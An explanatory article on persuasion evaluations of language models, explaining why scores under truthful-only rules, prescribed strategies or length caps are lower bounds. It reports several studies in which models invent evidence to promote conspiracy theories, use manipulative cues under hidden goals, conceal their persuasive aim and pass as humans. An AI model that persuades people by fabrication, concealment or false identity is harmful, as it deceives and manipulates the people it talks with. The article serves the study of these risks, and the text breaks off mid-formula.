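# Disclosure of Tactic Restrictions in AI Persuasion Evaluations

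## What a persuasion score measures and how tactic rules limit it

A persuasion evaluation measures how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model's messages change what people, or simulated people, believe or do. Universities, government institutes and AI developers run these tests on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Persuasive chatbots could help with health advice or education, but much of the interest in testing them comes from worry about scams, disinformation and political influence. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). Developers often publish their own results in a system card, the document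 that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests.

Many persuasion tests limit how the model may try to persuade people. Researchers may tell it to stay truthful or to use one method of persuasion, and its safety training may stop it from trying some tactics at all. Any such limit is a tactic restriction, whatever its source. These restrictions are often sensible, but they change what the score means. Many readers look to a persuasion score to learn the model's worst-case capability, which is the largest effect it could produce for someone who places no limit on its tactics.

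### From conversation to score

A persuasion test needs a persuader, a target, a measurement before and after, and a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used all of these to compare AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a 0–100 scale. Software then randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political subject. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the stance again. The score is the difference in second ratings between the persuaded and control groups, adjusted for the first ratings, in percentage points (pp). In the first two studies the AI persuaders scored about 13.9 pp.

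The control group is needed because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument. *DeliberationBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how LLMs influence users' views, had a quarter of its participants talk with the chatbot about travel as a control. Six of the twelve topics studied concerned people's dealings with AI chatbots, so chatting with one might itself have shifted opinions.

A persuasion score depends on what the control group receives. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group information cards that leaned towards one side. Their results therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder baseline to beat than a chat about travel.

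Sometimes the target is a second LLM playing a person. These tests are cheap to run, and researchers have built many. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. Among the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical order. A model's score on one of these tests may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

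### Opinions, actions and attempts

Researchers count different things as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists attitude change, policy support, stated intention, compliance and how effective people think a message is. Some of these are much closer to actual behaviour than others. The main distinction here is between opinion outcomes, such as a rating on a scale, and behaviour outcomes, such as signing a petition or donating money.

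In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the versions of an AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, and in the second of two studies the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. A prompt to supply facts about the issue ranked among the best for changing opinions and last for signatures.

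These correlations rest on only eight strategies, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The data therefore do not prove that the two outcomes are unrelated, but they do rule out assuming that a limit established for opinion change also applies to donations or signatures.

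Efficacy is also distinct from propensity. Efficacy is how much a model's attempts change beliefs or behaviour, while propensity is how often the model uses a given kind of tactic under stated conditions, whether or not the tactic works. Akbulut and colleagues measured both. When they gave the model a hidden goal and steered it towards manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses on public policy contained at least one such cue. When they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, 8.8% did. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants in the public-policy task, though some outcomes in the finance and health tasks did differ. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore poor evidence of how much it influences people.

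### Where the limits come from

Identifying what a restriction removes requires some idea of the full range of tactics, and Jones and Bergen (2024) offer a usable classification in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence. Manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Jones and Bergen see no bright line for the selective use of facts, for example, and a rule against false statements would still allow that tactic.

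The simplest restriction is an explicit ban in the prompt. In a truthful-only condition, researchers tell the model to use only accurate claims, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did in one arm of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. A ban can also exclude rational tactics rather than false claims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a "No Facts" prompt told the AI to persuade without counterevidence, critical thinking or any other reason-based strategy.

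A prescribed strategy also limits the model, by naming the single method it should follow. In the donation study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation to the charity achieves. Telling a model to supply facts does not restrict it to true claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under an information prompt and 78% under other prompts.

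Caps on length or speed restrict tactics, though readers may see them only as technical settings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed an AI persuader to roughly the pace of the debaters by shortening its messages from 294 words to about 55 and delaying its replies, which would otherwise have been almost immediate, by 92 seconds. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The model was still allowed to argue from evidence, but the cap limited how much evidence it could present.

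Safety training can limit tactics even without instructions from the tester, because a model may decline the task or do something milder without saying so. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, and point out that the result therefore reflects both ability to persuade and willingness to try. Developers can reduce this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions that rarely or never refuses on safety grounds, but outside researchers usually have access only to the released product.

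Ethics review limits studies even earlier, at the design stage. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment with people, so they measured outcomes that fall short of significant harm.

These limits serve different purposes. A truthful-only rule or an ethics exclusion can protect participants, and may lower the score as a side effect. For opinion change, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose an information prompt because earlier work had found it the most effective, so that prompt narrows the model's options in order to raise the score. They capped length to find out why the AI was winning. All of these limits reduce the tactics the model can use, but they probably leave it at quite different distances from its best performance, and readers can't tell how far from the word "restricted" alone.

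### The lower-bound argument

Let T be the full set of tactics and S the set that a test permits, so that S is part of T. A tactic here can be a single device or a whole plan that combines several. Fix the model, the audience, the outcome and the control group, and let e(t) stand for the average effect when the model follows tactic t. Write M(S) for the largest value of e(t) among tactics in S, and M(T) for the largest value among all tactics. Every tactic in S is also in T, so a search through T covers everything in S and possibly something better:

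M(S) ≤ M(T)

An actual test run does not search through S. It yields the effect, call it s, of whatever the model happened to do under the rules. That cannot exceed the best the rules allow, which gives

s ≤ M(S) ≤ M(T)

The score from a restricted test is therefore a lower bound on worst-case capability. Treating it as an upper bound would require separate evidence that the excluded tactics add nothing and that the model used the permitted ones as well as it could.

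The bound holds only under the conditions in which it was measured, including the same audience and outcome. The audience matters because in the *Levers* experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the average condition moved participants by 9.4 percentage points overall, but by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. The outcome matters because opinions and signatures are only loosely related.

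Sampling error may also push a study's estimate of s above the true value, so the cautious figure is the lower end of the confidence interval. The AI in the donation study raised giving by 21.3 pp of a £1 bonus, with an interval from 16.6 to 26.0. The safer statement is therefore "at least 16.6 pp" for people like those participants and a gift of that size.

The bound still holds if the model uses a forbidden tactic despite the rules. The score s then no longer describes performance within S, but the tactic still belongs to T, so M(T) is still at least s.

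Suppose a hypothetical model has only three tactics, and mixing them never beats using the best one alone. True facts move opinion by 8 points, false claims by 10, and a false identity by 12. Researchers run a facts-only test, the model performs as well as the rule allows, and they report a score of 8. This result supports the claim that the model can move opinion by at least 8 points, but not that 8 points is its maximum. Someone who lets the model pose as another person would get the true maximum of 12 points, which is 50% higher than the reported score.

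### Why permission is not enough

Suppose the researchers in the invented example try to fix this by lifting the restriction and testing again with a prompt allowing any tactic. This is a permissive condition, one that allows or invites deceptive and manipulative tactics. The model switches between its three tactics, does none of them well, and scores 6.

Permitting more tactics does not ensure that the model picks the best one. The model scored 8 in the facts-only run and 6 in the permissive run because it made a poor selection from T in the second. M(T) is still 12, and the two runs together support only the conclusion that it is at least 8. They do not show that dishonesty is ineffective or that 6 is the most the model can score without restrictions.

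In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models only the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" and told others to use facts and evidence. The open instruction allowed any tactic, including facts and evidence, but its effect was 8.34 percentage points, against 10.60 for the narrower prompt. In a separate arm, the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information and saw no significant gain over the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points in that arm, so the comparison is a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be.

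A permissive run can fall short of the maximum because its score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and model version that testers use to draw out an ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of good elicitation by searching for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and extra training. They used cross-fitting, which selects the best combinations in one part of the data and measures their effect in another. Using separate data matters because the highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Their estimate was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. This is a maximum over only the combinations they tried, so it too is a lower bound on M(T).

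The argument in symbols gives the direction of the error but not its size. Treating a truthful-only score from a well-prompted model as the ceiling is nearly right if the excluded tactics add almost nothing in practice, and badly wrong if they add a great deal. Costello and colleagues found that an accuracy rule sharply reduced an AI's success at promoting conspiracy theories, so the difference is not always small. Evidence is needed to establish how large the gap between s and M(T) is for particular models, audiences and outcomes. It is also needed to establish whether someone with only the published paper or system card can tell that a gap may exist, since a reported effect of 8 points looks the same whether the model was allowed to lie, forbidden to, or refused to.

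## Experiments that forbid or permit false claims

To measure how much a truthfulness rule lowers a persuasion score, researchers need two tests that differ only in the rule. Costello and colleagues came closest, with four experiments on 3,996 American adults. They kept the procedure much the same and changed the model or its instructions from one experiment to the next.

### The same theory, argued both ways

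Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued, so every rating had room to rise or fall. Software then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. After a short text conversation, they rated their belief again, and the score is the change in rating. The researchers left out a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

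An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Promoting a theory therefore nearly always meant arguing for a false conclusion, and debunking it meant arguing for a true one.

In Studies 1 and 2, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued, so both are permissive conditions. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to drop almost all refusals, in effect a helpful-only model. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. Study 3 was a truthful-only condition. It also used the standard model, but its prompt removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments, with accuracy and persuasion as joint goals.

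The table gives Costello and colleagues' results for these three experiments. Belief changes are in points towards the side the model argued for, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show what share of the claims supporting the model's side were false.

| Experiment | Promoting | Debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (1,092 people): refusals removed, invention allowed | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
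| Study 2 (814 people): standard model, invention allowed | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3 (818 people): standard model, accurate claims only | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to invent claims, debunking, the true side, had no significant advantage over promoting on average in Study 1 or Study 2. Debunking did produce more very large changes. In Study 1, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model debunked, compared with 7% when it promoted. An evaluator concerned about rare, drastic changes of mind would read these data differently from one who looks only at averages.

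Removing the refusals made little difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without refusals, and the two versions had similar effects. Safety training therefore barely restricted this model's tactics on this task.

Because the permissive condition could expose real people to false claims, everyone who had talked to a promoting model learned afterwards that it might have lied. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

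### What the accuracy rule cost

Study 2 and Study 3 used the same model with different instructions, so comparing them gives the best estimate of the rule's effect. Promoting lost about 7.3 points. If the two samples are independent, the published intervals imply a true loss of between 5 and 10 points. Debunking lost only 1.9 points, and the same calculation gives a range from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 5.

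Costello and colleagues call the debunking effects statistically equivalent across the studies. That is a little strong, since a 5-point loss would be a large part of a 12.9-point effect. Still, the rule clearly reduced the false side's effect more, by about 5.4 points (1.4 to 9.5 by the same rough calculation).

The comparison has two weaknesses. Study 3 recruited its own participants, so people were not randomly assigned to the restricted or unrestricted model, and the researchers label all its results exploratory. Its participants were also younger, averaging 48 years of age against 59 in Study 2. Still, the drop is unlikely to be due to a sample that was harder to persuade, because debunking worked about as well as before and age did not reliably predict how easily people were persuaded in the pooled data.

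The other weakness is that the prompt changed in two ways at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from withdrawing the permission to invent and how much from adding the rule. This matters for reading other studies because a prompt can also omit any mention of honesty. Such a prompt falls somewhere between those in Study 2 and Study 3, but these data do not show where.

### Whether the model obeyed

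A model may not follow a truthfulness rule in its prompt, so a truthful-only score needs evidence that the model complied. Costello and colleagues used one AI model to break each conversation into separate claims, and another with live web access to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring below 40 as false. GPT-4o mostly followed the rule. The share of false claims on the promoting side fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average accuracy rating rose from 67.5 to 85.6.

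The researchers also checked whether the model was still trying to persuade. In Study 3, it argued for the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When they read 60 of the others, they found the model had often started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 21.0), and the overall score of 4.6 includes them.

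In the conversations where the model argued for the theory, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect in Study 2. A little over half of the total loss therefore remains even when the model tried. The rest comes from conversations in which it argued for the wrong side. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to this second cause, but these figures only partly support that. The split is rough because the conversations where the model tried are not a random sample. The model may have argued for the theory mainly when it had more true material to use.

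Of the two causes, only weaker arguments reflect a real loss of persuasive capability from staying accurate. A determined user could reduce drifting to the other side without making false claims, by writing a better prompt or discarding failed conversations. The score of 4.6 therefore probably understates even what GPT-4o could do with accurate claims.

The rule also allowed the model to mislead with selected facts, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. They think this explains why promotion still worked at all under the rule.

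One of their later analyses suggests that the false statements contributed less to persuasion than the main result implies. It looked at the most accurate quarter of conversations in each study. In Studies 1 and 2, where the model was allowed to invent claims, these conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the averages for all promoting conversations. Under the rule in Study 3, they raised it by only 5.1 points. If accurate conversations could raise belief by about 11 points without the rule, the rule must have changed more than the number of falsehoods. Perhaps it made the model volunteer more context and concede more doubts. The theories may also differ, since the most accurate conversations in Studies 1 and 2 could be the ones about theories with some truth in them.

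### Newer models without the rule

GPT-4o was already old when these results appeared, but in Study 4, with 1,272 participants, Costello and colleagues let four newer models invent evidence. When promoting the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points (19.9 to 26.4), Grok 4 by 20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 (11.1 to 21.2), while GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote them. Study 4 had no truthful-only condition, so it is unknown how much an accuracy rule would reduce these models' persuasiveness.

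Claude, Grok and Gemini may not lose the same share as GPT-4o, because they differed widely in how much they used the permission to lie. False claims made up 40.7% of Claude's supporting claims, 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's, yet Claude had the largest effect of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher rate of lying did not guarantee more persuasion. A model that argues mainly from accurate claims might lose less under a rule against false claims, or it might depend heavily on a few well-placed false ones, and only a matched test could show which.

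As a measure closer to behaviour, Study 4 also had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points across the models. Promotion by Claude raised it by 8.8 points and promotion by Grok by 8.5, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. So permission to lie produced large changes in belief but small ones in what people said they would post. The gap between truthful and permissive scores may therefore be quite different when researchers measure sharing instead of belief.

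### Accuracy and persuasion on political issues

Conspiracy theories are unusual because one side has so little true evidence to cite, while most political disputes offer real evidence to both sides. *Levers*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues with 76,977 participants. None of its standard prompts told the model to be truthful, so there is no truthful-only score to compare. The researchers did fact-check 466,769 claims, using a model with web search. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

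Changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people by 3.5 percentage points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. For the open models the researchers had tuned themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

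In the *Levers* data, the most persuasive combinations produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Those figures imply that inaccurate claims rose from about one to seven per conversation, while accurate claims rose from about five to sixteen. The false claims may be what persuades people, but the data fit at least as well with another explanation, which is that models that say more to support their case make more claims of both kinds.

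Hackenburg and colleagues compared conditions while adjusting for the total number of claims and found no sign that extra inaccurate claims added persuasion. Training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations also raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without a significant change in persuasion, so greater accuracy need not reduce the persuasion score. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly said that the paper reports that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasive power, but does not claim that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

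Only the Llama-3.1-405B arm described earlier used a prompt that invited fabrication. The model scored 0.73 points lower with that prompt than with the ordinary information prompt (p = .157). That p-value implies an interval from roughly −1.7 to +0.3, so a large benefit from this prompt is unlikely.

The result is weaker evidence about lying in general, because the deception prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The difference between Costello's promoting arms with and without the rule was about 17 points, on a slightly different definition of a false claim. The deception prompt also let the model decide when fabrication would help, and it replaced most of the advice in the information prompt, such as citing specific studies and answering common misconceptions, with encouragement to fabricate. So Llama may have gained a little persuasiveness from lying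 and lost a little from poorer guidance. A cleaner test would have kept the whole information prompt and added permission to fabricate.

Prompts that invite deception go back at least to Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), which included a deceptive prompt condition. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as evidence that each new generation of models persuades better than the last. Later work has made the deceptive condition easier to interpret by fact-checking what the models said and, in the conspiracy experiments, by checking that they were trying. Without those checks, a reader can't tell whether the lies failed to persuade or the model barely lied. Later work also moved to longer exchanges, and in the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41%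 more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it.

### Banning facts instead of falsehoods

A truthfulness rule forbids a model to make up claims but lets it use evidence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested nearly the opposite restriction. Their chatbots argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to keep their arguments general and to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning. These instructions were much like the "No Facts" prompt in *Just the Facts*.

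In the Canadian experiment, a chatbot with the ordinary prompt raised the share of people who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points (4.5 to 9.9). Banning it from using facts reduced the gain by about two thirds, to 2.5 points (0.4 to 4.5). The effects of the two prompts did not differ significantly for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. These non-significant results are weak evidence that the ban made no difference in those cases, but it would be unwise to treat the Poilievre result as typical.

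Proportionally, that two-thirds loss is about as large as GPT-4o's when it had to promote conspiracy theories truthfully. If a paper reports only that its model worked under restrictions, readers can't tell which kind of ban applied, and the two kinds would call for very different guesses about what the model might do without a ban.

The election experiments are also easy to misclassify. The ordinary prompts that Lin and colleagues published for the candidate experiments ask for a "fact-based" approach, which is weaker than an explicit instruction to be truthful, and contain no outright ban on false claims. In a further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the prompt for the control chatbot, which argued that cats are better than dogs, explicitly forbids false statements, but the prompts for the chatbots that argued about the measure do not. Yet in a commentary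 quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that the models spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A reader who relied on the commentary would probably classify all these results as truthful-only scores, and would have to check the published prompts to find the mistake.

A real truthful-only arm would also help show whether an enforced rule affects both sides of an election equally. Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims. An enforced rule might therefore weaken one side's persuasion more than the other's, or it might have little effect on either if the inaccurate claims contributed little to persuasion. The experiments had no arm that could distinguish between these possibilities.

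### A deceptive goal and a free choice of tactics

Researchers also use "deceptive" to describe the direction in which a model pushes people, as Liu and colleagues do in a study whose earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author. They recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one, which they call truthful and deceptive persuasion respectively.

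The labels describe the persuader's goal but not the tactics it could use, so comparing the two conditions is not the same as comparing a truthful-only condition with a permissive one. A persuader can push a wrong answer with accurate but selective facts, or support a right answer with an invented source. In Study 2 of the conspiracy experiments, the debunking model had a truthful goal but was allowed to lie, while in Study 3 the promoting model had a misleading goal but was instructed to be accurate.

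People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher (82.4%) when Claude steered people towards the right answers, and 15.1 points lower (55.1%) when it steered them towards the wrong ones. In a second study with the model DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 8.3 points higher and 17.5 points lower, respectively.

These numbers may look like an advantage for falsehood because quiz scores had more room to fall than to rise. Claude's help could add at most 29.8 points, while its misdirection could remove up to 70.2. It achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. Liu and colleagues also note the limited room for improvement. Which direction looks stronger depends on whether the effect is measured in points or as a share of the possible change, so this study gives little support to the idea that a model does better when it argues for something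 false.

It does show that misleading people can become less effective with repetition. Each quiz taker faced the same persuader for ten questions. Agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After quiz takers kept a correct answer with high confidence despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The researchers looked for this pattern after the fact, so it needs confirming. If the pattern holds, a dishonest persuader is most effective in a single short conversation.

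Participants in the conspiracy experiments had no such chance to learn, because they talked to the persuader only once, on a subject where claims would have been hard to check mid-conversation. In Study 1, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting model.

### Why the gap varies

The most likely reason for the difference between promoting and debunking is the strength of the true arguments available. A model can debunk a false theory well with facts, so a truthfulness rule removes little that it needs, whereas a model promoting the theory has to rely on coincidences and half-relevant facts. The rule seems to have made the claims less convincing without making them much scarcer. Conversations averaged 12.6 checkable claims about the theory in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3, both sides combined.

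If that is right, a truthful-only score should be close to a permissive one when the model argues for a well-supported position. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for example, the researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus view of academic economists and forbade it to fabricate evidence or use deception. The rule probably made the model only slightly less persuasive. In a test about a fraudulent investment, the same rule could remove most of the tactics a real scammer would rely on, and the score would then be a poor measure of the danger.

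Policy questions fall somewhere in between, and there is little evidence on them. The *Levers* data suggest that false claims add little to persuasion, but the data come from models that persuaded mostly by giving a lot of information, with one weak attempt at deliberate fabrication. Inventing a scandal about an opponent, as a campaign might, is a different tactic, and none of the *Levers* prompts called for it.

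The measured gap between permissive and truthful scores also depends partly on elicitation, or how the model responds to its instructions. If a model rarely lies when permitted to, as with Llama, the two scores will be close and the truthfulness rule will seem to have little effect on persuasion. If a model argues for the opposite side when told to be accurate, as GPT-4o sometimes did, the rule will seem to reduce persuasion more than accuracy itself does.

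The gap can even be negative. Llama scored slightly lower when invited to fabricate, though the difference could be due to chance. Lifting a restriction cannot lower the best possible score, so if the drop is real, either the model fabricated ineffectively or people recognized the fabrications.

These results rule out a simple correction factor for truthful-only scores. In the conspiracy experiments, lifting the rule against false claims multiplied GPT-4o's promoting score by about 2.6. Applying that factor to the truthful debunking score of 11.0 would predict a permissive score of nearly 29 points, but the actual score was 12.9. The two cases involved the same model, rule and kind of participant, and differed only in the side argued. Measuring how far a truthful-only score falls below the maximum therefore requires a permissive test of the same model on the same position.

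## Experiments that prescribe a strategy, including donation trials

A prescribed strategy limits the model to one kind of tactic, whereas a truthfulness rule only rules one out. How much this lowers the model's score depends on how good the strategy is and how closely the model follows it. The best evidence on both factors comes from two 2026 papers with Kobi Hackenburg as first author. One is about petitions, and the other compares AI with expert human persuaders and ends with a donation trial.

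### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment in the petition paper compared strategies. In March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 9,950 British adults and had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) try to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the welfare of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and finished the form. About 1,000 people talked to a model using each strategy, and about 2,000 had a neutral conversation as a control.

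The researchers first told every persuading model to persuade the participant to sign and not to reveal that intention. They then added one of eight strategies to the instructions.

| Strategy | What the prompt asked the model to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the seven methods below, or use none | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
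| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Impact efficacy | Give concrete evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
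| Issue information | Supply facts and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 pp |

All eight strategies beat the control conversation. Their effects differed by more than chance would explain (p = .002), but not by much, since the largest was about one and a half times the smallest. The combined prompt led the next best strategy by 2.5 points, but this could easily be luck, because with 1,000 people per strategy the standard error of a difference between two strategies is roughly 2 points.

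Opinions were far more sensitive to the choice of strategy. Support for the petition rose by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations depending on the strategy, and some strategies had no significant effect. Prescribing a poor strategy can therefore lower the score in an opinion test to nearly zero, whereas the worst strategy's result in this signing test was about a third lower than the best.

The narrow range among the eight methods suggests that restrictions to methods like these hardly matter for behaviour, but it is weak evidence about methods that were not tested. All eight were fairly respectable. The researchers took their strategies from established research, including studies of voter turnout and vaccination, and none of the descriptions in the paper asks for false claims, threats or a false identity. The combined prompt was broader than the others, but it offered only the same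 seven methods, so it did not invite deception.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to changing behaviour, and that the choice of technique may matter less. That is plausible, but the shared instruction to secure a signature may also have produced most of the effect, whatever strategy came after it. The second experiment did not include an arm with that instruction but no strategy, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

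### Following the strategy and hiding the aim

A score under a prescribed strategy is hard to interpret if the model did not follow it. To check whether the models complied, the researchers asked participants how strongly they had experienced each of the seven mechanisms, such as feeling moved or making a plan. Each single strategy generally produced its highest rating on the mechanism it was meant to trigger, and the combined prompt produced high ratings on nearly all seven. The models therefore seem to have followed their instructions at least roughly. However, participants' ratings are an indirect check, and a model could have stressed one method while also using several others.

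The instruction to hide persuasive intent is also a tactic rule, but it is hard to classify because it both forbids one approach and requires another. The model cannot take the honest approach of openly saying what it wants and why. It must conceal something, which brings the conversation closer to what Jones and Bergen call manipulation, even when every stated fact is true. Every persuading model received this instruction, so there is no comparison group for estimating its effect. Openness might have reduced the number of signatures by putting people on guard, or increased it by making the model seem more trustworthy.

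The aim stated in the prompt also limits the score. In the first petition experiment, participants could also donate part of a study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked to a persuading model gave 4.9 pp more of it. This effect is small compared with that in the later donation trial, but the researchers had instructed the models to get a signature, so 4.9 pp is a poor guide to how much money the same models could have raised if asked to seek donations.

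In exploratory analyses, the effects on opinion were concentrated among participants who did not already support the petition, and the effects on behaviour among those who did. A strategy chosen for one group may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

### Information as the method for changing opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had to choose one strategy before they began comparing AI with human experts. In Studies 1 to 3, which measured opinions, they gave every AI persuader the information prompt that had done best in the 2025 *Levers* experiments. They released the first version of the paper in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and later revised it under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

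The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. The first was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The second was 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the third was 19 professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 career conversations behind them. Compared with the control conversation, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 pp, the tournament group by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary crowd workers by 4.7. The AI persuaders followed one prescribed method and moved opinion by about 13.9 pp in the first two studies, more than any of the human groups.

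How much more the AI could have done with a free choice of strategy is uncertain. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the information prompt performed best of eight, about 0.9 points ahead of the next best. One of the other prompts let the model choose from a menu of strategies, so prescribing information probably raised the average score, though it may not have suited every model equally well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple prompt with one asking for facts, in a survey experiment on the minimum wage and university tuition for undocumented students. The choice of prompt had a significant effect that varied across models. A prompt that is best on average can therefore hold a particular model back, and results averaged over models cannot be used to identify which one.

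This design also concealed from participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The scores therefore apply to an AI that people could take for a human, which would be hard to arrange on platforms that label their chatbots. This may matter less than it seems, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which labels on AI-written messages did not reduce persuasion.

### Capping speed and length

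In addition to using the information prompt, Study 2 made some of the AI persuaders match the debaters' speed and message length. Software could delay the replies, but length was harder to control because the models followed a word limit only loosely, with some going over and others under.

The researchers dealt with this by changing the requested length every day. Let *E* be the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already complete. The next day's target was

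(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

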